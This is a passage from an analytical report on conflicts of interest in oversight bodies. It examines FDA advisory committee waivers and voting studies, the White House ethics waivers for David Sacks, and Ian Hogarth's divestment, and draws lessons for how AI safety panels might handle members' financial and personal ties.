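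An oversight body can still collect better evidence than most now have. It could ask a reviewer without ties to score a sample of cases before hearing the connected reviewer's opinion, and keep both scores. If the reviewers scored a model, the body could later check which of them had predicted the faults that users and outside researchers found after release. If they scored a grant, it could ask a specialist from another field to judge the finished work without knowing who had supported it.

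The method works better for bodies that make many decisions. The Long-Term Future Fund's 820 or more grants might have been enough to detect favouritism as large as that in Spain, but probably not an effect as small as the one Li found. An evaluator that tests a dozen models a year would need a very long time to get a clear answer. Until then, it has good reason to be stricter than NIH about who does the testing, because it is unlikely to learn from its own record that it has been too lenient.

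## Granting a waiver or requiring divestment: the FDA and US government posts

Recusal won't work when a committee needs one particular expert or when a conflict affects nearly everything a person does in a post. An oversight body can then let the person take part under a waiver or make them sell the conflicting holding. The FDA regularly faces this choice with the outside experts who advise it on drugs and medical devices. In 2025 the White House faced it with David Sacks, the technology investor who advised President Trump on AI, and applied the same criminal statute that the FDA uses.

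### From form to decision at the FDA

Suppose the FDA invites a pain specialist to a committee meeting about a new opioid. The committee will vote on whether the agency should approve the drug, and the agency will consider the vote but make the final decision itself. Like most committee members, the specialist is a special government employee, a temporary official who works for the government for no more than 130 days in any 365. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, describes the procedure:

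1. The specialist fills in a confidential form about current financial interests linked to the meeting's topic, including those of a spouse, dependent child or business partner. The form also covers relationships that might make the specialist appear partial.
2. Staff in the FDA's ethics office look for financial conflicts and for "appearance issues", such as a close relationship with a company involved in the meeting.
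3. If they find either, they and the staff of the FDA centre running the meeting decide whether to recuse the specialist or seek permission for them to take part. The specialist may also choose to withdraw.
4. Permission means a waiver for a financial conflict, or an authorisation for an appearance issue. A separate office, which works with all the FDA's committees, obtains the necessary reviews and approval.

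The whole procedure depends on what the specialist chooses to report. Officials told GAO that they don't check other sources because they consider them unreliable or not directly relevant. An AI oversight body should also check company filings and staff pages, which can prompt a useful question to the member even if they are incomplete.

The FDA is more lenient with guest speakers, who present information but don't vote. It can let a speaker with a conflict take part without a waiver if the speaker acknowledges the interest at the meeting. An AI panel could hear from a company's engineer the same way, without making the engineer a member.

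### The three tests

US law provides three kinds of permission, each with its own test.

| Permission | What the agency must find | Does the FDA publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(1) | The financial interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of the person's work | Yes |
| Waiver under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(3), for special government employees on federal advisory committees | The need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict | Yes |
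| Appearance authorisation under 5 C.F.R. 2635.502 | The government's interest in the person taking part outweighs the concern that a reasonable person might doubt the integrity of the agency's work | No |

A member with a very large shareholding should fail the test for a 208(b)(1) waiver however badly the committee needs them, but could get a 208(b)(3) waiver if they were hard enough to replace. The appearance authorisation also depends on whether the need for the member outweighs doubts about their impartiality, but it covers matters such as friendships and past jobs and doesn't lift the criminal ban on financial conflicts.

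When the FDA grants a waiver, it must publish its reasons and the type, nature and size of the interest at least 15 days before the meeting. Officials also announce the waiver at the meeting. They don't publish authorisations because, they say, federal ethics rules generally require them to keep the information on members' forms confidential.

Other agencies have handled publication differently. The Biden White House's *Ethics Waivers and Authorizations* page listed both kinds of permission by name. But anyone who wants certain older 208(b)(1) waivers has to email a request form to the Office of Government Ethics (OGE), so a waiver can be legally public and still hard for most people to find.

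The FDA's approach to publication would suit AI safety poorly because it discloses shareholdings but not the close relationships that are so common in the field. An AI body could at least publish the number of authorisations it grants and the broad category of tie involved in each.

### What happened at the opioid meetings

GAO examined all 17 meetings that the FDA's two opioid committees held between June 2018 and May 2025. The FDA issued 496 invitations to members, about 29 per meeting. Members were absent because of a conflict of interest 15 times, or about 3% of invitations. The FDA granted one financial waiver and seven appearance authorisations, and the public could read its reasons only for the waiver.

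The 3% figure probably understates how often the committees lose an expert because of a conflict. It covers people the FDA contacted who then did not take part, so it would leave out anyone the agency never approached because staff already knew about a conflict. It also counts invitations rather than people, and the same person may have received several.

The FDA's other drug committees had similar results. Between June 2018 and the end of the 2024 fiscal year, 17 sets of non-opioid meetings produced 2,566 invitations, 123 recusals and 51 waivers. Nearly half of the waivers went to members of the cancer drugs committee, which also had 57 of the recusals. The highest waiver rates were in two smaller committees, pharmacy compounding (five waivers for 82 invitations) and gastrointestinal drugs (six for 104).

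Eight of the 17 committees needed no waivers. One of these, the committee on hormone and metabolic drugs, met eight times and issued 175 invitations. This is some evidence that panels without financial waivers are possible in a specialised field, although it doesn't show whether the FDA had to accept less expert members. Some members might have had appearance authorisations, which GAO doesn't break down by committee for these meetings.

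### A waiver for $25,000 to $50,000 in shares

The opioid committees' only waiver was for a meeting in January 2025, when one of the committees was considering an injection for leg pain caused by a slipped disc in the lower back. A member owned shares worth between $25,000 and $50,000 in two competing companies. The FDA decided that the committee needed the member's expertise in the interest of public health, and that the shareholding was too small to be likely to affect the member's service. It also took into account that the shares made up less than 5% of the member's investments, excluding property.

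The member had a financial incentive to oppose the injection, because a new competitor could reduce the value of the shares. Suppose approval would have lowered both companies' share prices by 2%. The member would have lost between $500 and $1,000, which seems unlikely to sway many people with investments of that size. If approval had threatened to halve the share prices, the loss would have been between $12,500 and $25,000, and the waiver would be much harder to defend. The FDA therefore needs to consider both the size of a holding and how much the decision could change its value.

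The 5% comparison also depends too much on the member's wealth. A $50,000 holding is below 5% only if the member has more than $1 million invested. A less wealthy specialist with the same shares would look more conflicted, and a much richer one could own millions of dollars' worth and still come under 5%. The percentage may be a reasonable guide to how much the member would care about a loss, but the public also needs the dollar amount.

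Selling the shares before the meeting might have made the waiver unnecessary. Listed shares are usually easy to sell, so an AI body should ask for a sale first and explain in any waiver why a sale wasn't practical. Needing someone's expertise is a reason to have them at the meeting, but it doesn't explain why they should keep the shares.

### How strict the FDA should be

In 2007 Congress tightened the FDA's rules by capping the number of waivers relative to the number of places at meetings, and it lowered the cap each year until 2012. Waivers became less common, and GAO cites two studies, by Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) and by James Cooper and Joseph Golec (2019), that associated the fall since late 2008 with the new law.

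Congress removed the cap in 2012, and waivers stayed rare. From 2015 to 2024, members with waivers made up between zero and almost 4% of meeting participants each year. The FDA apparently didn't need a permanent legal limit to keep the number low, though the cap may have had a lasting effect by forcing staff to look harder for people without conflicts.

An agency can reduce its number of waivers by leaving seats empty or by choosing members who know less about the subject, so a low number isn't necessarily a sign of success. The FDA's annual reports cover vacancies as well as waivers, and an AI body should publish both, or outsiders could mistake a shortage of experts for a lack of conflicts. A waiver for $5,000 in shares also counts the same as one for $500,000 under a cap on the number of waivers. A limit on the size of the holding would better target the severe cases.

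The FDA has been much less successful at explaining its decisions. It used to publish guidance with ten steps for deciding whether a committee member had a financial conflict and whether the committee's need for the member outweighed it. It withdrew the guidance in 2019, intending to update it for the 2012 law and other changes. In March 2026, more than 13 years after Congress required new guidance, a draft replacement was still under review. GAO recommended that the FDA set a deadline and publish its current method in the meantime, and the health department generally agreed.

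The missing guidance matters because individual waivers don't show whether staff treat similar members alike. If one member with $50,000 in shares gets a waiver and another has to withdraw, there may be a good reason for the difference, but outsiders have no published standard to check it against.

In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from its committees wherever the law allowed, citing low public trust and the need to avoid potential conflicts. Federal law requires an industry representative on some committees, including those that advise on new drugs. Under the opioid committees' charters, an industry representative can attend but not vote, and the conflict-of-interest rules don't apply to the role because the representative is there to speak for industry.

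Removing industry representatives from FDA advisory committees may make the committees look better, but it doesn't address the voting members' interests. Everyone at the meeting already knows whom an industry representative speaks for. An AI panel would probably gain more from checking its voting members' disclosure forms than from excluding a company's openly declared, non-voting representative.

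### The White House waivers for David Sacks

Sacks co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures and kept working there while serving as the White House's AI and crypto adviser. Like the FDA's committee members, he was a special government employee. But his job covered policy for two industries, and Craft had invested in both. He could not have recused himself from every decision affecting AI companies and still done the job. The practical choices were to sell the holdings, narrow the job or obtain waivers.

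By March 2025, he and Craft had divested more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of which was his own, according to an official ethics memo cited in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025). He was also selling stakes in AI-related companies, including Meta, Amazon and xAI. The White House issued two waivers for much of what remained.

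The crypto waiver is dated 5 March 2025. Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted it in detail in a letter to OGE, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). Through Craft, Sacks still held hard-to-sell shares in private crypto companies, and these shares made up less than 3.8% of his total investments. White House officials acknowledged that his work could affect the shares' value but concluded under 208(b)(1) that the interest was not substantial enough to be likely to affect his service.

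The FDA used very similar reasoning for its committee member, but the amounts may have differed greatly. For someone with $1 billion invested, 3.8% is $38 million, at least 760 times the value of the committee member's shares. The White House may have been right that the holdings were too small to influence someone so wealthy, but outsiders couldn't check because Sacks's actual total isn't public. Warren asked OGE to provide it.

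The waiver for AI investments followed the same approach. *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (The New York Times, 2025) reports that Sacks received both waivers in March, but the White House did not post the AI one online until 13 June (Axios, 2025). The FDA's rule of publishing waivers 15 days in advance would have let people object before he started work under the waiver.

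The newspaper's reporters counted 449 AI-related companies in which Sacks still had a stake, directly or through Craft. The White House had classed only 11 of these as AI interests, and the other 438 as software or hardware companies. Palantir, for example, was classed as a software company, although it advertises AI-powered automation. Forty-one of the companies had "AI" in their names. White House officials wrote that many of the software companies did not yet use AI materially in their core business, but were likely to in future.

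Neither count measures the conflict well. Almost any software company can now advertise an AI feature, so some of the 449 might gain very little from AI policy. But 11 is probably too few, because much of Sacks's work could help companies that use AI as well as those that build it. In December 2025, for instance, he helped shape an executive order challenging state AI laws. A useful waiver would have grouped the companies by how much such policies could change their value, whatever label each company used.

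Kathleen Clark, a government ethics specialist at Washington University in St. Louis, called David Sacks's waivers "sham ethics waivers" in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). She argued that they lacked rigorous, objective analysis and were intended to let Sacks profit from his position. She also compared them to a presidential pardon granted in advance.

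The comparison with a pardon applies to some extent to every 208 waiver, including the FDA's, because they all permit what would otherwise be a crime. Clark's complaint about the analysis is more persuasive, because the public documents omit the values of the remaining stakes and the dates of the sales, so readers can't tell how large the conflict was or when it ended. Her claim about the purpose of the waivers is harder to establish, because it depends on the officials' motives.

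Sacks replied that he had sold investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars, at a substantial cost to himself, and that OGE had approved the waivers. His spokeswoman told The New York Times that OGE had decided which types of AI company he needed to sell. The White House said he had sold or begun to sell over 99% of his holdings in companies that could raise conflict-of-interest concerns. It also said he had stayed out of matters affecting his finances until he had sold the relevant holding or received a waiver.

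These replies answer the suggestion that Sacks made no sacrifice, but the 99% figure depends on which companies officials counted as a concern. As for OGE's approval, Warren pointed out that the crypto waiver recorded only that the White House had consulted OGE, and described the final decision as the White House's own. If OGE did agree, publishing its advice would have strengthened Sacks's case considerably.

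One disputed holding was Craft's 7.8% stake in BitGo, a crypto company that works with issuers of stablecoins, which are designed to keep a constant price. The stake was worth more than $130 million at BitGo's 2023 valuation. Sacks promoted a law on stablecoins that passed in July 2025, and BitGo announced that its service fitted the new rules perfectly. The spokeswoman said the law contained no specific benefit for BitGo, which may be true, but a law can raise a company's value without singling it out.

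According to *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026), Sacks left the post in March 2026, when he reached the 130-day limit. The days did not have to be consecutive, so he could stay in the role for more than a year. In September 2025, lawmakers sent him a letter asking whether he had already exceeded the limit (Office of Senator Warren, 2025).

He then became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and still held that position in July 2026, when the Revolving Door Project, a group highly critical of Sacks, profiled him in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). The group also reported that Craft had exited BitGo that year. The council's other members include Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. If the members serve as special government employees on a federal advisory committee, the White House can use the 208(b)(3) test.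 It would then have to decide whether the need for Zuckerberg's advice outweighs the conflict created by his Meta shares.

### Ian Hogarth's divestment in Britain

The British government had faced a similar problem in June 2023, when it chose the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead its new AI taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute and later the AI Security Institute. Hogarth had invested in several AI companies, including Anthropic. The government announced in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that he would sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models, the large models behind products such as chatbots, or safety tools for them.

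The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's official register, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, lists four investments that fell directly within the taskforce's work: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. By February 2025 Hogarth had sold the first three. He had also sold his stake in another AI company, Faculty, although officials considered it outside the taskforce's scope. He kept his shares in Stability AI but arranged to receive no personal financial gain from them.

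The most unusual part of the agreement was the sale price, which officials fixed at the shares' value when Hogarth became chair. He therefore could not profit from anything that happened to the companies after he took the job, including anything the taskforce did. An official selling at the market price has a reason to delay if they expect the company to do well. The fixed price removed that reason, so the missing sale dates in Hogarth's register matter less than those in Sacks's documents.

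A fixed price protects the seller from loss if the shares fall in value and gives the buyer a bargain if they rise. The register doesn't name the buyers, so an outsider can't rule out that a friend or business partner received the gain. An AI body that uses a fixed price should confirm that the buyer has no close tie to the seller.

Hogarth remained a general partner at Plural, an investment firm, and chaired Phasecraft, a technology company. He agreed to stay out of Plural's decisions to buy or sell companies directly within the institute's scope, to give up any direct financial interest in those companies, and to keep the institute's non-public information from his outside businesses. He could still benefit as a passive minority investor in a fund. He also agreed to recuse himself from procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest.

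The government was slow to make the details public. In October 2023 the department's most senior official, Sarah Munby, told a House of Lords committee that she had gone through Hogarth's direct and indirect holdings with him. Four months after his appointment, she was still putting measures in place for each one. She refused to publish their signed agreement because it was commercially sensitive (Munby, 2023). The later register is much more informative, and shows that a government can explain such an arrangement without publishing the whole contract.

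Hogarth's case weakens the argument that private shares are too hard to sell. Three of the companies he had to leave were private start-ups, and where he kept the shares, he gave up the gain. Sacks's position was more complicated, since he held many of his hundreds of stakes through Craft, a firm with other investors. But even if Craft could not sell them, he could perhaps have promised to give away any increase in their value while he was in office.

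The cost to the official is a stronger objection. Anyone who sold Anthropic shares at their June 2023 value gave up a very large profit. Some good candidates would refuse the post, particularly those who had earned their shares as employees and had little other wealth. The UK government used more flexible terms for a later AI adviser with a stake in Faculty. The adviser had to try to sell the stake as soon as reasonably possible, and the department's top official would decide whether they could keep any gain made since the appointment. Flexible terms might attract more candidates, but a fixed rule is easier to apply equally.

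Divestment can't remove a conflict created by a second job. Matt Clifford, the founding chair of the British research agency Aria, took a role managing international affairs at Anthropic and initially planned to keep both jobs. The chair of a parliamentary committee called this a "clear conflict of interest". According to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, Clifford then decided to leave Aria but stayed temporarily, with safeguards, while ministers looked for a successor. For someone who leads an oversight body, resigning from one job is usually the only adequate remedy.

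### What a sound waiver must state

The FDA and White House cases suggest what an AI oversight body should put in any waiver:

- **The decisions it covers.** A waiver for one meeting is easier to justify than one for all AI policy. It should list what the person may not do and give an end date.
- **The size of the interest.** Readers need a range in dollars as well as a percentage of the person's wealth, including holdings through funds.
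- **The effect of the decision.** The body should estimate how much the holding could gain or lose, and which result would benefit the person.
- **The test and the reasons.** If the interest is supposedly too small to matter, the body should explain why. If it needs the person's expertise, it should report how many other people it approached.
- **Why a sale or recusal won't work.** If the person will sell later, the waiver should give a deadline and explain who keeps any gain in the meantime.
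- **Who approved it.** This includes whether the ethics adviser agreed, since consultation alone tells readers very little.

The body should publish the waiver before the person starts the work it covers, and update it when they sell a holding or take on new duties.

Suppose a panel is comparing the safety tests of five AI companies. One member used to work for one of the companies and owns $30,000 to $40,000 of its shares, about 4% of her investments. She can't sell the shares until May. The panel could let her help write the chapter on testing methods, but not rate any of the five companies, because a low rating for a competitor could also raise the value of her shares. In the waiver, the panel would report that it had approached six other specialists, of whom four worked for the companies and two declined. She would have to sell her shares within 30 days of the restriction ending and give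 any gain since her appointment to a charity with no role in AI. If the methods chapter could substantially raise or lower her former employer's value, the panel should refuse the waiver and invite her as a guest speaker instead.

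## Checking whether ties change decisions: evidence from FDA votes

A waiver depends on a prediction that the member's tie will do little harm to the committee's advice. Researchers can test that prediction at the FDA, because committee members vote on the record and officials announce many of the members' financial ties at the start of a meeting. A 2005 committee meeting on the risks of three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors alarmed critics. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) reports that members who had received consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. If the members with consulting fees had not voted, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

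Critics had good reason to pick out a meeting like this one, but it might have been unusual. Several research teams have examined much larger sets of votes.

### The argument over ties to competitors

Peter Lurie, who then worked for the consumer group Public Citizen, and his colleagues read the transcripts of 221 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a financial conflict. For the analysis of votes, the team used one yes-or-no question about a specific drug from each of 76 of these meetings.

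Committees with a larger share of conflicted members were not significantly more likely to support the drug. The team then recounted the votes without the conflicted members. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, but the outcome stayed the same at every meeting. (One sentence in the paper's discussion gives the direction the wrong way round.)

The 31 meetings are weaker evidence of bias than they look, because many of the votes were unanimous. If a committee votes 12–0 for a drug and two members have conflicts, removing their votes cuts the margin from 12 to 10, even though they voted like everyone else.

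Comparing members with and without conflicts at the same meeting is more informative, since they heard the same evidence. Lurie's team did this by calculating a relative risk, the chance that a conflicted member votes yes divided by the chance that another member does. For members with any conflict it was 1.10, so if 60% of the other members voted yes, about 66% of the conflicted members would. This estimate came from only 23 meetings, because unanimous votes can't contribute to the comparison.

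Oddly, the effect came from members with ties to a competitor of the company seeking approval (the sponsor), who were more likely than their colleagues to vote for the sponsor's drug. Members with ties to the sponsor itself seemed less likely to vote for it, but there were only 11 such meetings, so this could easily have been chance.

The FDA objected that Lurie's team had counted every yes vote as a vote for the drug industry's interests. A member who owns shares in a competitor would normally gain if the committee rejected the drug. The FDA therefore saw yes votes from such members as votes against their own financial interests, and as evidence that money did not bias the votes.

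The agency then hired a consultancy, Eastern Research Group, to extend the data to early 2008 and add committees on medical devices and biological products such as vaccines. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) covers votes from 172 meetings, including 74 from Lurie's study. The table gives the relative risk of a yes vote in each study, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets.

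| Member's tie | Lurie and colleagues, 2001–2004 | Ackerley and colleagues, 2001–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | 0.74 (0.39–1.39) | 0.85 (0.66–1.10) |
| Competitor | 1.20 (1.12–1.28) | 1.13 (0.98–1.29) |
| Either | 1.10 (1.03–1.17) | 1.07 (0.95–1.21) |

The larger study's estimates point in the same directions, but all three intervals include 1, so chance could explain them. In a second test, the consultants simulated how the conflicted members would have voted if they had behaved like their colleagues. In the simulation, members with ties to competitors cast about 82 yes votes. They really cast 95, a statistically significant difference. Ackerley and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence that members tended to vote for their own financial interests.

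The FDA wanted to know whether members vote for the result that would benefit them, which is the right question about someone who owns shares in one competitor. Lurie's team also wanted to know whether people who take industry money are friendlier to the industry's products. They suggested that a tie to any drug company might be a sign of a favourable attitude to industry, which would be a bias and not a conflict of interest. The FDA also assumed that a new drug always hurts its competitors. But a new drug could help them, for example by making doctors more willing to prescribe that type of drug, so a vote for a competitor's product doesn't prove that a member is independent.

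Neither team was neutral. The FDA was paying the consultants to study its committees, and Public Citizen had threatened to sue the agency over disclosure in 2001. But Public Citizen shared its data and the consultants largely reproduced its results, which is reassuring.

When the consultants recounted the votes without conflicted members, the outcome changed at 7 of 139 meetings. Four results became ties and two ties were broken. The only full reversal was a 9–6 vote in 2007 that the benefits of FluMist, a flu vaccine, exceeded its risks for certain young children. These changes don't show that the conflicts mattered, because removing any few members can change a close vote. A fairer test would compare them with recounts that leave out the same number of randomly chosen members without conflicts.

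People also disagreed about how much influence is acceptable. Lurie told the Los Angeles Times, in *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*, that nobody would tolerate conflicts on a jury just because they hadn't changed the verdict. John Calfee, an economist at a business-oriented think tank who sometimes consulted for industry, thought the same results showed that leading doctors mostly put their reputations ahead of money. The jury comparison is a strong argument about public trust, but a court can replace a juror with almost any adult, while a committee on a rare disease has far fewer people to choose from.

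### Ties to one company and ties to several

Both teams counted members with ties to both the sponsor and a competitor under both headings. Pham-Kanter (2014) separated these members from those whose only ties were to the sponsor. The study was also much larger, covering 1,379 voting members and 1,168 questions at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It included 15,739 "question-votes", each of which is one member's vote on one question.

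Pham-Kanter reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of a yes vote are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so a member with a 60% chance of voting yes has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 1.49 multiplies those odds by 1.49, to about 2.24, or a 69% chance. The 60% starting point below is only an illustration.

| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Chance of a yes vote |
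|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Seat on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 88% |

These figures are easy to misread. Hayes and Prasad (2018), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest at FDA Drug Advisory Committee Meetings*, wrote that members with ties to the sponsor were 1.49 times more likely to vote for its product. That would raise a 60% chance of a favorable vote to 89%, an increase more than three times as large as the actual one.

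A nine-point increase in one member's chance of voting yes seldom changes a committee's decision. Suppose a committee has 13 members, each with an independent 60% chance of voting yes. The other 12 will split evenly about 18% of the time, leaving the thirteenth to decide. If that member has a tie only to the sponsor, the tie will change the result at roughly one meeting in 60. This helps explain why Pham-Kanter found an effect on votes while Lurie's team found no changed outcomes. Several conflicted members would have a larger effect, as would one member who persuaded the others.

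The advisory-board estimate is large but imprecise. A rough calculation from the published p-value gives a plausible range of about 1.6 to 15 for the true odds ratio. For members with ties on both sides, the range is 0.8 to 1.75. That includes 1.49, the estimate for members with ties to one company, so the study doesn't show that ties to several companies are harmless, or even that they matter less than ties to one.

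It is also hard to know whether the ties caused the votes. A company has good reason to invite experts who already like its drug onto its advisory board, and those experts might have voted yes without being paid. In either case the committee includes someone likely to favour the sponsor, but ending the payments might change that person's vote only if the money had influenced it.

### What this would mean for ties to AI companies

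A former employee who owns shares in one AI company and has no connection to the others has an exclusive tie. An investor with stakes in four AI companies has non-exclusive ties, as does an evaluator that several developers pay for testing. Which kind of tie is worse depends on the decision.

Suppose one panel member owns $50,000 of shares in company A, and another owns $50,000 of shares in each of companies A and B. The panel is rating the safety of A's new model. A good rating would raise A's shares by 4% and lower B's by 3%. The first member would gain $2,000 and the second only $500. But if the panel were considering a rule for the whole industry that would lower both companies' shares by 10%, the first member would lose $5,000 and the second $10,000.

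| Decision | Tie to one company | Ties to several companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rating that company's model | Gains from a lenient rating | Gains and losses partly cancel out |
| Rating a competitor's model | Gains from a harsh rating | Gains and losses partly cancel out |
| A rule that restricts all the companies | Gains from a weak rule, unless the rule would hurt competitors more | Gains from a weak rule at every company |

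Votes on a single company's drug resemble the cases in the first two rows, so an AI panel can learn little from them about the third. Yet many of the most important decisions about AI concern the whole industry. A panel could reasonably be stricter about exclusive ties when it judges one model and about broad ties when it advises on legislation.

The panel would also need to check that the ties are balanced. Someone with $500,000 in one company and $5,000 in another effectively has an exclusive tie. A policy that automatically excused people with several ties would give a conflicted member a reason to take money from a second company. The FDA data provide no evidence that loyalties offset each other as shares can. A tester with a close friend at each of two companies might be reluctant to criticise either.

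The closest AI equivalent of the advisory-board members is an outside researcher who regularly advises one company on its models or safety policy. Given the size of the FDA result, that researcher should not vote on the company's safety claims, even if the fee is small.

### Expertise, waivers and later votes

The 2007 law that limited the FDA's waivers let economists study what happens when a committee excludes more people with conflicts. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that members' average expertise fell sharply. They also found that committees became more likely to vote for approval, which Congress presumably hadn't expected from stricter rules.

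One possible explanation is that specialists notice more faults, as the reviewers did in Boudreau and colleagues' grant competition. But drug applications and the FDA's own practices may also have changed around 2007, and more yes votes don't necessarily mean more mistakes. Cooper and Golec also found that the effect of conflicts depended on how a conflict was defined. Under the FDA's narrow definition, conflicted members were slightly more likely to vote for approval, but under a broader one they were significantly less likely to. Expertise and other personal characteristics predicted the votes better than conflicts did.

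Khan, Elsolh and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration*, examined 476 votes at 34 meetings of the FDA's gastrointestinal drugs committee between 1998 and 2018 and found no clear link between ties to the sponsor and votes. Only 33 votes came from members with such ties. The odds ratio for those members was 1.18, with a confidence interval from 0.56 to 2.39, so the result is compatible with both Pham-Kanter's 1.49 and no effect. The study gives clearer evidence that conflicts became less common, with the share of votes from conflicted members falling from about a third before 2006 to 10% or less in each later period. No member had a tie to the sponsor from 2006 onwards.

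Votes by members with conflicts may still have mattered on the cancer drugs committee, which has received many of the FDA's recent waivers. In 2021 the committee reviewed uses of three immunotherapies, drugs that help the immune system attack cancer. The FDA had allowed these uses under accelerated approval, a faster route that relies on early evidence. Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial* reports that members with waivers voted to keep the uses on the market more than three-quarters of the time, while other members did so two-thirds of the time. Without the members who had waivers, one of the six votes would have had a different outcome.

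An increase from two-thirds to three-quarters is an odds ratio of 1.5, almost the same as Pham-Kanter's. The similarity may be a coincidence, since six votes by one committee are a very small sample. But the increase does mean that a waiver can decide a result. An AI panel should therefore report each vote both with and without the members who had waivers, so readers can see whether the outcome depended on them.

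Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand (2026), in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and described the evidence on whether ties affect members' votes as mixed. That seems right. The financial ties that the FDA allows probably have a small effect on average, but a close relationship with a single company may have a large one.

### Payments after service

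A company can also pay an adviser after the vote, when the adviser no longer has to file a disclosure form. Reporters for Science (2018) used public payment records for 2013 to 2016 to check 107 doctors who had served on committees that reviewed 28 drugs between 2008 and 2014. They found that 40 had later received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers of the drugs or from competitors. Of those 40, 26 received more than $100,000, and seven received more than $1 million.

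The data don't show that the payments were rewards for helping the companies, which is how Axios described them. Much of the money was for research, some of it went to the doctors' institutions, and companies would want to work with leading specialists whether or not they had served on a committee. A better test would compare members who voted yes with members who voted no, or with equally prominent doctors who never served.

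The payments still matter, because a member who expects work from a company has a reason to please it even without a deal. The FDA told Science that members must disclose a prospective employer but not payments they anticipate. FDA staff may also expect work from companies. Hayes and Prasad cite a study of 26 cancer and blood-disease reviewers who left the agency between 2001 and 2010. Fifteen of them later worked or consulted for the industry.

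AI oversight bodies should expect the same problem, since AI companies hire from evaluators and government institutes and can offer large salaries. Some medical organisations ask clinical guideline authors to avoid financial relationships with affected companies for a period afterwards. An AI panel could ask its members to wait, say, a year before accepting a job, fees or shares from a company it has assessed. A longer wait would offer more protection but would be a lot to ask of part-time volunteers in a field with so few employers. The panel could at least ask former members to report such payments for a few years, and it could publish the totals.

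### Patient representatives and public speakers

FDA committees also include people who represent patients and consumers. They seldom receive money from drug companies directly, but the charities they help run often do. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, looked for these indirect ties at 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one representative was active in an advocacy organisation that received pharmaceutical money that year. At 11%, the money came from the sponsor of the drug under review.

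The study didn't examine how these representatives voted, so it can't show that the funding influenced them. But it found that the FDA's disclosure form can easily miss such ties, because the section that covers them, "Other Involvements", takes up about 2% of the form and doesn't mention advocacy organisations. Representatives often didn't disclose the ties at the meetings, though some may have told the agency privately. An AI panel that appoints someone from a charity to speak for the public should ask who funds the charity, including whether a foundation controlled by an AI company does.

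The link between money and opinion is much clearer among members of the public who speak at FDA meetings. In the studies that Gentilini and colleagues reviewed, the odds of supporting the drug were 3 to 6 times as high for speakers with financial conflicts. Much of this difference probably comes from the choice of speakers, because sponsors sometimes pay for supporters to travel to a meeting. Nobody has established how much the testimony affects the committee's vote.

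### What the votes leave out

A committee member with a conflict may influence colleagues who have none, as Lurie pointed out to the Los Angeles Times. If a respected specialist with ties to the sponsor persuades the whole committee to vote yes, comparing the votes of conflicted members with those of other members shows no difference. The comparisons of whole committees were meant to catch this effect, but they could easily miss it because committees also differ in the drugs they review.

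Discussion may matter more than voting. The FDA has said that members have their main impact through discussion, and a former commissioner, Robert Califf, proposed moving away from what he called "gladiator votes", according to Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate?*. Many AI panels write reports by consensus and never vote. They could ask each member for a private written judgement before and after the discussion. If members regularly moved towards a conflicted colleague's view, the panel would have a reason to look more closely, although the colleague might just have had the best arguments.

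The studies also cover only the people the FDA allowed to vote. Officials had already excluded those with the most serious conflicts, so the small average effect doesn't show that the exclusions were unnecessary. And the votes can't show what a committee lost when someone stayed away. In 2005, a committee discussed whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar could harm the heart. No cardiologist took part, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict.

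Undeclared ties are another problem. Science checked the journal disclosures of the 17 doctors who received the most money after serving. Eleven had reported support from competitors around the time of their service, and five of them had also reported support from the sponsor, but the FDA had publicly noted none of it. Past ties often go unmentioned too. Hayes and Prasad cite a study in which 27% of 385 meetings had at least one voting member with a past financial tie. Researchers who rely on FDA announcements will count such members as having no conflict. If those members also favour the sponsor, the conflicted and unconflicted groups will look more alike than they really are.

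Like the peer review studies, these leave out friendship, marriage and shared housing, which is their most important omission for AI safety.

### The dismissal of the US vaccine committee

In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. Kennedy said the dismissals were necessary to free the committee from industry influence, according to the USC Schaeffer Center's *Conflicts of Interest on CDC Vaccine Panel Were at Historic Lows*. He had earlier claimed that 97% of its members had conflicts.

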